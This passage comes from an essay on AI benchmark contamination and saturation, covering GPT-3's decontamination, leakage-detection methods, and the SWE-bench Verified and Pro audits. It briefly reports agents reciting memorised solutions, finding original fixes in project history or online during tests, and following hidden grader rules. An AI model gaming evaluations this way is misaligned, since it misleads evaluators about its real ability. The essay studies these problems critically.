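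The papers scored models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Correcting the errors reduced the complex model's lead in one paper from 0.14 to 0.01 and removed it in the other three. The leaks affected the simple models too, but the complex models gained more because they can fit spurious patterns more closely. Leakage therefore changed the ranking of the models, which was the subject of the papers. According to the Princeton list, nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers.

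### GPT-3 and the cost of starting again

Kapoor and Narayanan could correct the civil war data and retrain the models. This is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of the web, where benchmark builders also publish their tests. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that most, perhaps all, public test sets with answers eventually end up in the standard collections of training text.

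OpenAI's researchers tried to follow the old rule of keeping test data out of training when they built GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), they searched the training data for overlaps with their benchmarks and tried to delete them, but a bug left some in place. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they kept it and tried to measure how the remaining overlaps affected its results. By their account, developers at the time commonly trained large models without investigating contamination at all.

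GPT-3's developers made a "clean" version of each benchmark by removing every question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data. They compared the model's score on the clean version with its score on the full benchmark. If leaked questions had helped, the clean score should have been lower. On a quarter of the benchmarks, the filter flagged more than half the questions, but most scores hardly changed. The developers looked more closely at the exceptions.

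| Benchmark | Questions flagged | What the researchers found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP (reading) | Over 90% | In every overlap they inspected, the training data held the passage but not the question and answer | Reported the scores |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 29% | The clean score was 3 points lower | Added an asterisk |
| Winograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 45% | The training data held 132 of the items in another format, and the clean score was 2.6% lower | Added an asterisk |
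| Five tests of predicting text | Almost all | Too few clean questions remained | Withheld the scores |

The PIQA result shows why such comparisons are hard to interpret. A model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less, lost about as much on the clean questions as the larger one, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They could not prove it. Easier clean questions could also have hidden a real benefit from memorisation, but the researchers thought this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero.

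The check was a serious one and led the researchers to withhold some scores, but it searched only for shared wording. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher, objected that question answering, translation and arithmetic could draw on memorised text that such a filter would not easily detect. DeepMind's researchers instead deleted training documents that closely resembled test documents. They measured resemblance as the number of short phrases two documents share, divided by the number that appear in either. They also noted that new benchmarks keep appearing and that retraining is expensive, so filtering the training data once is not enough.

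### How to look for leaked questions

Searching for shared text is still the most direct way to detect leakage. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, searched its training data for every eight-word phrase in the mathematics and science benchmarks its developers considered most prone to leakage. They then used a language model to find training examples with a similar meaning, and read the closest ones themselves. They concluded that large-scale contamination was very unlikely, but that filters like theirs could not rule out all leakage.

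Outsiders can rarely run such a search because they don't have the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that only 9 of 30 models came with public information about overlap. For the rest, outsiders have to infer from a model's behavior whether it was trained on test data.

One way to detect leaked test data is to check whether a model can reproduce or recognize it. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (Samuel, Zhou and Zou, 2024) describes a test that gives the model the name of a dataset and the first part of one item. If the model supplies the rest almost word for word, it has probably seen the item. Another version shows the model four wordings of an item, three of them with synonyms swapped in, and asks which is the original. But the original tends to read more naturally,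 so a model may choose it without having seen it.

Another method uses the order of the questions. Every dataset has a standard order, the one in its published file. If a model has never seen the file and the items do not depend on one another, it has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. The tester therefore compares

log p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

the log-probability that the model gives the *n* items in their standard order, with its value for many shuffled orders. If there are 99 shuffles and the model has not seen the file, the standard order has only one chance in 100 of coming first. The method needs the model's internal probabilities, which Samuel and colleagues could not get for GPT-4 or Claude 3. It can also miss a model that saw the questions in a different order. A related method, Min-K%, looks at the least probable words in a text, on the theory that a model will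 find fewer surprises in a text it has seen.

Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its developers finished collecting training data. The model cannot have memorised the later questions, so a sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that some of the earlier ones leaked. The drop could also mean that the later questions are harder, which is why the GSM1k team had people solve both its new arithmetic problems and the old ones.

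### How far the methods can be trusted

Samuel and colleagues applied five methods for detecting leakage to several leading models of the time and eight benchmarks. The fifth method, their own, has a model choose which of several items comes next in the dataset. If the methods all detected leakage, their results should have been strongly correlated. The strongest of the ten pairwise correlations was 0.32, and the other nine were between -0.20 and 0.20.

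The researchers also trained one model, LLaMA-2, on known shares of six benchmarks, replacing the original answers with step-by-step solutions. None of the five measures tracked the true share. After training on a quarter of the GSM8k training questions, the model picked out the original wording of such questions 37% of the time, down from 60%. The Min-K% measure changed on every set, including three test sets kept out of training, so it may have responded more to a benchmark's general style than to particular questions. Some samples were very small (the completion test used only ten items), so the experiment is better evidence that the methods were unreliable than of how unreliable each one was.

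Newer methods do better, at least on texts that models saw in their original form. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) compares eight methods on 11 models, using 129 datasets known to be in the models' training data and up to 179 known not to be. With the false-alarm rate at roughly 5%, the best method detected 116 of the 129 and the second best 110. The other six detected between 16 and 51, with Min-K% detecting the fewest.

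A clean result from a weak method is therefore poor evidence of a clean benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite a study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 audit outcomes were correct, and they work out what an audit can detect. Suppose a method gives every question a suspicion score. Let *e* be the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, measured in standard deviations of the unseen ones, and let *m* be the number of questions. An audit with a 5% false-alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting leakage if the leaked share is at least about

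α = 2.49 / (e√m).

The invented benchmark described at the start had 300 leaked questions out of 1,000. With *e* = 0.5, an audit would usually detect any leaked share above 16%, so it would probably catch this leak. With *e* = 0.2, the threshold rises to 39%, and the audit would often miss the leak. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small samples, so it is only a rough guide. They recommend that anyone who reports finding no leakage also report how much the audit could have detected.

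### Keeping the questions out

Benchmark builders have also tried to prevent leakage by putting a canary string, a long random code, in every file of a test set. Developers can search their training data for the code and discard any page that contains it. A model that can complete the code from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on such a page. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, uses a canary string. The protection depends on developers running the search, and it fails if someone copies the questions without the code.

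Encrypting the test data needs less cooperation. The benchmark's builders publish the file in scrambled form with a key, so people can read it but a program collecting web pages gets only meaningless characters. Anyone who posts the unscrambled questions can undo this protection.

Private questions are safer still. The AI company Imbue had people write private versions of public benchmarks, matching their style as closely as possible. But outsiders cannot inspect private questions, and a developer can use them to advertise its own product. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched with a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it had built or checked the test.

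Time-stamped questions avoid some of this secrecy. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each of its programming problems appeared, so testers can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. This method requires a steady supply of new problems, and two models tested on problems from different months may not have been given equally hard tests.

None of these measures removes copies already in circulation, and developers still report scores on many older, unprotected benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained further to become assistants. Each model was given some solved examples and a benchmark question, then allowed to keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test set, with their answers. The paper counted a question as leaked only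 if the model reproduced all of it and the reference answer, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing.

Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in one case reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. DeepSeek's model recited 9.1%. Before any correction, the Baidu model had the highest average score of the four models across 20 benchmarks, at 85.2. When the team marked every recited question as wrong, the Baidu model's average fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

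The recitations are very strong evidence of leakage, but the corrected score does not measure the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the recited questions without the leak. The last column of this table follows from the other three and gives the Baidu model's accuracy on the questions it did not recite.

| Benchmark | Reported score | Questions recited | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
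|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 100% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 98.6% | 85.4% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 91.2% | 80.1% | 17.2% | 86% |

A comparison like the one for GPT-3, using the last column, would put the gain from leakage on GSM8k at about five points, whereas the team's correction subtracts 74. The first calculation assumes the model had not seen the questions it failed to recite, and the second assumes it could not have solved any that it did recite. The true effect could lie anywhere between them, and only fresh questions could narrow the range.

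Keeping a test's grading rules secret may not be enough either. The same study examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, an AI agent, on tasks that hidden tests grade automatically. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked the agent to list its instructions, it included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, which the task never mentioned. A trained musician might guess those ranges, so this example alone is weak evidence. But the agent stated hidden rules while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with only one for its predecessor. In an earlier study that the team repeated, Schaeffer and Räuker had edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and the agent kept following the hidden rule.

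### Scores with footnotes

Developers now openly acknowledge the problem. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the model's testing, has a section on decontamination. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks in which models fix real bugs in public software projects. In early 2026, OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the reference solution or exact task wording for some problems in one version of SWE-bench.

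That April, OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with a score of 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer version of SWE-bench. According to Ganhotra, the score carried an asterisk and a note that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 shortly before, with a score of 64.3%. In a footnote quoted in the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic said that memorisation screens had flagged some of the problems, but that the model still improved on Opus 4.6 when those problems were excluded.

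In the blog post, Ganhotra objects that Anthropic did not say which problems it had flagged or what the score would have been without them. His broader complaint is that companies know enough to qualify their main numbers but keep publishing them. He wants every leaderboard score to come with a record of leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the questions. OpenAI's researchers had published something close to that for GPT-3 six years earlier.

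A German research consortium went further in July 2026. It had released Soofi S, an open model, together with its training data. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports that outsiders then found rephrased test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, in one of the training datasets, both in English and in machine-translated German. The dataset was meant to contain only rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no separate training set, but its test questions are in a file section labelled "train", so the program that assembled the data included them.

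Nobody on the team had noticed the leak. During training, the model's GPQA score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, much as its scores on other tests did. The original announcement had credited the choice of training data for the model's 9.6-point lead over an Nvidia model of the same design on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the benchmark. After the discovery, the consortium removed GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages for all the models it had compared, and reported that their ranking had not changed.

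The consortium's members replied that the incident supported their approach, because outsiders could find the fault only in public data. That is fair, but it also means the team's own checks had failed. A consortium partner, which is not an independent tester, then confirmed the model's other results on questions it had kept private. The team now automatically compares its training data with all its test questions. If that check detects only shared wording, it could miss rephrased or translated questions, the kind that leaked this time.

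### Control or acceptance

In Star and Gerson's terms, developers may have brought leakage under control as a known artifact, or may merely have come to accept it.

There is a case that the field has leakage under control, because leaks have become more visible and developers have better ways to deal with them. In 2020, checking for leakage was unusual. Developers now screen their data, some report what they find, and the Soofi team withdrew its affected scores. Leaks may also do less harm than their frequency suggests. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text with varying numbers of copies of a mathematics test. More copies raised the score, but further training on fresh text weakened the effect, and long solutions were harder to memorise than short ones. On this view, readers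 can accept a score with a footnote about leakage because they know roughly how large the error is.

But a margin of error is a number, and the SWE-bench Pro footnotes did not give one. The models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment were also tiny by current standards, with at most 344 million parameters, and larger models can memorise more. The case for acceptance is that the questions are as exposed as before, many detection methods miss most leaks, and the suspect score still appears in the announcement. The main change is that readers no longer expect the score to be withdrawn.

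One way to decide between the readings is to ask whether a large leak would have changed the published number. It would have for GPT-3, whose developers withheld five scores, and it did for Soofi S, so both are cases of control. The asterisk on GPT-5.5's score left the number unchanged, which is closer to acceptance. Anthropic's footnote falls between the two, since it reports a check that could have failed but that covered only the comparison with the company's previous model. The check supports the claim that Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6, but it doesn't help a buyer comparing Opus 4.7's 64.3% with GPT-5.5's 58.6%, who would need to know how much memorisation had added to each score.

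## Replacing one benchmark with the next

SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark behind those two footnoted scores, replaced SWE-bench Verified, which had replaced the original SWE-bench. Machine learning researchers often adopt a harder benchmark and stop reporting the old one when evidence against the old one accumulates, or when the best models all score about the same on it. Like blaming the dataset, this is a peripheral change in Chinn and Brewer's terms, but it also lets researchers avoid working out what the old scores meant, a question that repairing the benchmark would raise.

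### Short-lived language benchmarks

GLUE, a 2018 collection of nine language tests that included MultiNLI, lasted about a year before models passed its estimate of human performance. In 2019, the builders of SuperGLUE, its successor, asked other researchers to submit harder tests. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) reports that they had to leave out most submissions because BERT already did at least as well on them as a majority vote of online workers. Eight tests remained, and models had effectively saturated all of them within two years.

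SWAG, which tests whether models can choose the next event in a story, was released in August 2018, and BERT matched human accuracy on it about two months later. HellaSwag, from the same team, followed in 2019 and used stronger models to select the wrong answers. GPT-4 reached roughly human accuracy on it in 2023, about four years later.

Both successor benchmarks were hard for the models of 2019 because their builders had chosen material that those models got wrong. This gave scores room to rise again, but the objection that Feng and colleagues had made to SWAG's filtering could also be raised against both.

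### Asking people to fool a model

Some researchers tried to avoid the cycle by building benchmarks that change as models improve. In adversarial data collection, people write questions for a current model, and the builders keep the ones it gets wrong. The builders then train a stronger model, and the writers try to fool that one. Adversarial NLI (ANLI), an inference dataset in the style of SNLI, went through three such rounds. *Dynabench* (2021), which presents an online platform for collecting data this way, quotes the ANLI team's hope for a "moving post" that would not saturate as static benchmarks do. GPT-3 scored barely above chance on ANLI when given only a few examples.

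Bowman, who had helped build SNLI, GLUE and SuperGLUE, and Dahl agreed that the old benchmarks were broken. But they argued that building a test from the questions a model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it a good test, and that it rewards models for being "different without being better". Suppose Model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, and the test's builders keep only the 200 it got wrong, so that it scores 0% on the new test. Model B is also right 80% of the time, but its mistakes are unrelated to A's, so it gets about 160 of the 200 right and scores 80%. The new test puts B far ahead of A, though the two are equally good. A team could even aim for this by training its model on different text from the model that the question writers had tried to fool.

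They also worried about coverage. If the model in the loop already handles negation, questions about negation disappear from the benchmark, and a later model can fail at negation without scoring lower.

In "What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (2021), Samuel Bowman and George Dahl preferred static benchmarks that meet four conditions: a test that is valid for the whole task, reliable labels, enough questions to detect real differences, and no reward for harmful social bias. The number of questions needed grows sharply as models improve. A few thousand can usually detect a rise from 80% to 81%. Detecting a rise from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many.

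### Why the rounds can stall

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how much improvement repeated rounds can guarantee. Hardt is the researcher who defends benchmarks on the strength of their rankings. In their mathematical model, each round produces a model *hₜ* that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current data. Annotators then find every case that *hₜ* gets wrong, and the organisers mix those cases into the data for the next round:

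Dₜ₊₁ = mix(D₀, D̄₀, D̄₁, …, D̄ₜ),

where D₀ is the starting data and D̄ₜ is the set of cases that *hₜ* gets wrong. The final answer to any question is a majority vote of the models.

If ε were zero, three rounds would be enough. Each model would avoid all its predecessors' mistakes, so no two would be wrong about the same case, and a majority vote of the three would always be right.

Three rounds still help a lot when there is some error in each. Assume the starting data represent all the cases of interest. The first model is wrong on a share of at most ε of them. Half of the second model's data consists of the first model's mistakes, so it can be wrong on a share of at most 2ε of those mistakes, and the two models are wrong together on at most 2ε² of all cases. The same reasoning gives limits of 3ε² and 6ε² for the other two pairs. The vote is therefore wrong on at most 11ε² of cases, which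 is 0.11% when ε is 1%.

Further rounds have no such guarantee. As the mixture grows, each old set of mistakes makes up a smaller share of it, so a new model can do worse on that set and still meet the target. With 20 equal parts and ε at 5%, a model could get one part entirely wrong and still pass. Shirali and colleagues prove that for some collections of cases, no number of rounds and no choice of weights brings the error below the order of ε². They also saw progress stall in simulations on two popular datasets.

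Wrong labels make the problem worse. Suppose 5% of the labels on a set of true-or-false questions are wrong, and a model answers 98% of the questions correctly. The model will disagree with the label on about 6.8% of the questions, and the label will be wrong in 72% of those disagreements. Annotators who collect the model's apparent failures will therefore collect mostly mislabelled questions. But in an ordinary benchmark, random label errors do little harm to rankings. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* even recommends spending a fixed labelling budget on one noisy label per item.

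The error can fall further, to the order of ε³, if the organisers run several of these sequences, combine the resulting models and start a new sequence from the combination. Shirali and colleagues doubt that anyone could manage many such layers in practice.

The theorem describes a worst case, and in practice data collection can keep improving models for more than three rounds. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) reports an experiment with 20 rounds of 550 hypotheses each. The researchers stopped when the models' performance began to level off. The two results don't conflict, because the theorem assumes that annotators find all of a model's mistakes, while workers in the experiment supplied only a small sample of them.

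### SWE-bench and its first replacement

The most closely documented case of one benchmark replacing another is in programming. SWE-bench, which a Princeton group released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a bug report or feature request, and must change the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs tests that the model never sees, which the project's programmers wrote when they made the original change. Some tests check the fix, and others check that nothing else has broken.

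OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, so a test that understated their ability would have been a hazard. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task in which users reported that a program ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the programmers had chosen in a later discussion, which the model could not read.

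OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers judged each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, 68.3% failed the review. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified and published the reviewers' judgements on all 1,699.

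GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The new set could simply have had easier tasks, so OpenAI compared scores on tasks that the developers had rated as equally difficult. Scores rose within each difficulty level too, which is good evidence that the developers' review had removed impossible tasks. OpenAI's announcement also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen some of the solutions.

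### The retirement of Verified

For the next 18 months, AI companies reported Verified scores with nearly every major model. By early 2026 the top score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same.

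The audit behind the announcement covered 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of all 138, the tests required details missing from the description. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour beyond what the description covered. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

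The 59.4% is a share of the 138 hardest tasks, although The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of all 500. Reviewers did not examine the other 362, so the true share of the benchmark could be higher.

The evidence of leakage began with GPT-5.2 solving 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost unsolvable from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only". The model's written reasoning included the fact that this setting had appeared around version 4.1 of the software, a detail that apparently came from the release notes. In Latent Space's interview *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, OpenAI researcher Mia Glaese says that this kind of finding set off the wider investigation.

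OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solutions, so another model checked that it had not given too much away. GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a fragment of the task description. Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced part of a description and its fix from little more than the task's ID number. These examples show that all three models had memorized material from some tasks. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks were affected, so the examples cannot show how much of any model's score came from memory.

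### Five months with Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI, a data company, had built Pro with larger tasks in several programming languages and made 731 of the tasks public. When OpenAI tested models for memorization of Pro, it found fewer and weaker signs than for Verified, and no model reproduced a complete solution verbatim.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard from Verified to Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows how much scores depend on the test setup. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% with a plain command line and 54.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. CAIS also found that models with a command line could search the project's saved history, or the internet, for the original fix. It blocked both routes in its own version but warned that other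 copies might still allow them.

Scores on the public part of Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of those 731 tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents that could run the code examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

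Two of the four main faults, overly strict tests and requirements that appeared only in the tests, had also been found in Verified. The third was descriptions that pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all the tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

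### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

| Fault | Effect on scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test too strict | Lowers them | A correct solution uses another function name and fails |
| Requirement missing from the description | Lowers them | The description covers one bug and the tests check three |
| Test checks too little | Raises them | An incomplete feature passes |
| Solution in the training data | Raises them | The model recalls the original fix |
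| Solution within reach during the test | Raises them | The model finds the fix in the project's history |

An unfair test lowers the score of a model that works only from the description. Leakage can cancel this effect, because a model that has memorized the original fix has also memorized the function name that the test requires. Passing an unfair task may therefore depend mainly on memorization.

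Unfair tasks therefore matter more as models improve. When GPT-4o was solving a third of Verified, it was failing hundreds of tasks because they were too hard for it. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks. If those include all 82 that the audit found faulty, only about 13 of its failures reflect a lack of ability. Glaese said that in its last months the benchmark measured how well an agent could guess what to call a function.

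Faulty tasks can also distort rankings. Suppose Model A solves 95% of Verified's other 418 tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones, for a score of 79.4%. Model B solves 90% of the 418 but passes half of the faulty tasks from memory, for a score of 83.4%. The defence of benchmarks as rankings fails here because the faults affect the two models unequally.

After OpenAI retired Verified, scores on it rose well above the maximum that its audit seemed to imply. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, no model should have scored above about 84%. R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. At 95.5%, Mythos 5 failed only 22 or 23 tasks, so it must have passed at least 59 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered them. It may also have become good at guessing what a project's programmers would do, which is a real skill but not the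 one the benchmark was built to measure. Or the audit may have been too harsh, since OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which means some may have been solvable.

Others had guessed at different ceilings. According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's original builders put the limit for Verified between 87% and 95%. When an earlier Mythos model scored 93.9%, a commenter on *Claude Mythos system card preview* had not been sure such a score was possible. Without an agreed ceiling, the audit and the scores can't show how much of the last ten points reflects ability.

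### Whether the retirements suited OpenAI

Both announcements drew suspicion. In February, The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, since a leaked benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are, especially the makers of open models. The July announcement came just after Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, had passed GPT-5.5 on Pro. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) relays complaints that OpenAI had treated the benchmark as authoritative until it lost the lead, then faulted it. That article is a repost of social media reactions and, by its own account, was edited with AI, so it is evidence of little beyond the suspicion itself.

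The February decision does not fit the suspicion well. OpenAI was criticising Verified, a benchmark it had helped create, and its first example of leakage came from its own model. The host of the Latent Space interview pointed out that the company was endorsing a benchmark on which it was far from the lead, behind even Gemini 3.

The July case is less clear. GPT-5.5 was already behind on Pro before Grok 4.5 appeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives Fable 5 a score of 80.3%, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5. By the time GPT-5.5 lost to Grok, OpenAI had therefore had a reason to dislike the benchmark for months. The audit took five engineers per task, which makes a reaction within days implausible, though OpenAI could still choose when to publish.

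Even if OpenAI had a self-interested motive, the faults would still be real, since anyone can read a task description and see that it never mentions the function name that the test requires. Self-interest is more likely to affect which benchmarks a company audits and which faults it looks for. OpenAI's February audit examined only tasks that a model kept failing, so it was bound to find faults that lower scores and could not find tasks that were too easy to pass. The July audit did look for tasks that were too easy. Outsiders could check the results more thoroughly if they knew which tasks the auditors had rejected. OpenAI released that information in 2024, but Ganhotra notes that it published no task-by-task labels with either retirement.

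### How often benchmarks saturate

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, most of which AI companies had used repeatedly in their own reports. For each they took the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and calculated

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE,

with SE standing for the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means that the top five are too close to tell apart. They counted a benchmark as saturated at 0.7 or above, and 29 of the 60 qualified.

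This "nearly half" depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large test sets from dominating the results, they replaced the number of questions with its square root. On a benchmark of 10,000 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance and the index is practically zero. Their formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points and an index of 0.47. When they tried the usual formula, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed at the same saturation level on the five-level scale. The comparisons between benchmarks are therefore more reliable than the overall count of saturated ones.

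Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend with age was not statistically significant. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than those with open-ended answers. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older on average, and the researchers could not fully separate the effect of expert involvement from that of age.

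Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have missed a large effect. Privacy guards against leakage, but even a perfectly secure benchmark will saturate once several models can do all its tasks. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation of a valid test can be good news. They recommend that builders decide in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark.

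### Learning from the last benchmark

Lakatos's lemma incorporation, applied to benchmarks, requires people building a replacement to name the assumption that failed in the old benchmark and check it in the new one. SuperGLUE's builders checked mainly that BERT did badly. SWE-bench Verified meets this standard much better because OpenAI identified unfair tests as the fault, had people check every task for them, and confirmed that scores rose for the expected reason. The reviewers still missed at least 82 faulty tasks, and Glaese said in the interview that three reviewers per task may have been too few.

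OpenAI had examined Pro for leakage before recommending it, and Pro had less than the benchmark it replaced, although by April OpenAI and Anthropic were both attaching notes about memorisation to their scores. Pro still repeated another of the earlier benchmark's faults, because it also took its tasks and tests from the history of existing software projects. OpenAI reported in the announcement recommending Pro that tests from this kind of source were often unfair, but it published no comparable audit of Pro's tests until five months later.

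Finding such faults late is partly excusable. Watkins said that reviewers spot an unfair test much more easily when they can compare it with a capable model's best attempt, and in 2024 such attempts were rare. OpenAI also says newer models have made large audits affordable. Even careful builders may therefore miss some faults until models are good enough to expose them. This excuse is weaker for Pro, because by February OpenAI already had capable models and a review method that had worked on Verified.

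The July announcement explained the unfair tests more fully. Programmers write tests to check the particular change they are making, often after a long discussion, and have no reason to allow for every other correct solution. OpenAI concluded that experienced developers should write new tasks specifically for testing models, and did not name an existing benchmark as a replacement. If the explanation is right, such tasks should have fewer unfair tests, which an audit could check.

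Companies adopted newer benchmarks without waiting for the answer, though Anthropic's June figures still included Verified, four months after OpenAI asked developers to drop it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a later Anthropic model led Terminal-Bench 3.0 with 43.5%, which leaves room for scores to rise. On Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel, the leader depends on the grading rule. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 in basic solutions, by 56.8% to 46.5%, but Fable 5 leads by 29.1% to 15.9% when the solutions must also satisfy a judge of coding taste and a list of design preferences.

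## What changed in claims and in reporting rules

A harder benchmark does not stop researchers from making the same claims about the next high score. Researchers also responded to hollow scores by sometimes claiming less and by adopting some rules about what a paper or leaderboard must disclose, mostly in academic papers. By 2025, however, the claims that reached the public came mainly from company announcements, to which those rules do not apply.

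### Arguments for claiming less

One of the best-known arguments concerned the word "understanding". Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, objected to papers and press reports that described language models such as BERT as understanding text. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) They defined meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker could intend to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. A model that learns only by predicting words sees a great many expressions but never the intentions behind them. Bender and Koller concluded that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it trains on.

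They illustrated this with two English speakers on separate desert islands who message each other through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", which followed similar messages in the past. But it has no useful answer when she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks.

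Bender and Koller's argument covers less than readers often assume. They exempted models that are later trained on labelled tasks such as reading comprehension, because the labels add information beyond the text. They also suggested that if a program that had never seen a translation learned to translate as well as one that had, this would mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. On that reasoning, a high translation score could never count against their conclusion. They did predict that a model trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Today's leading models also learn from pictures, human ratings and the results of running code, so their successes do not test that prediction.

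*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticised claims of general ability. Its title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the character Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He passes through oddly chosen rooms until a door marked "Everything Else" leads him back outside. Raji and colleagues argued that a benchmark of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" is like this museum, a finite collection that somebody chose, and that the ability it is supposed to represent extends far beyond it.

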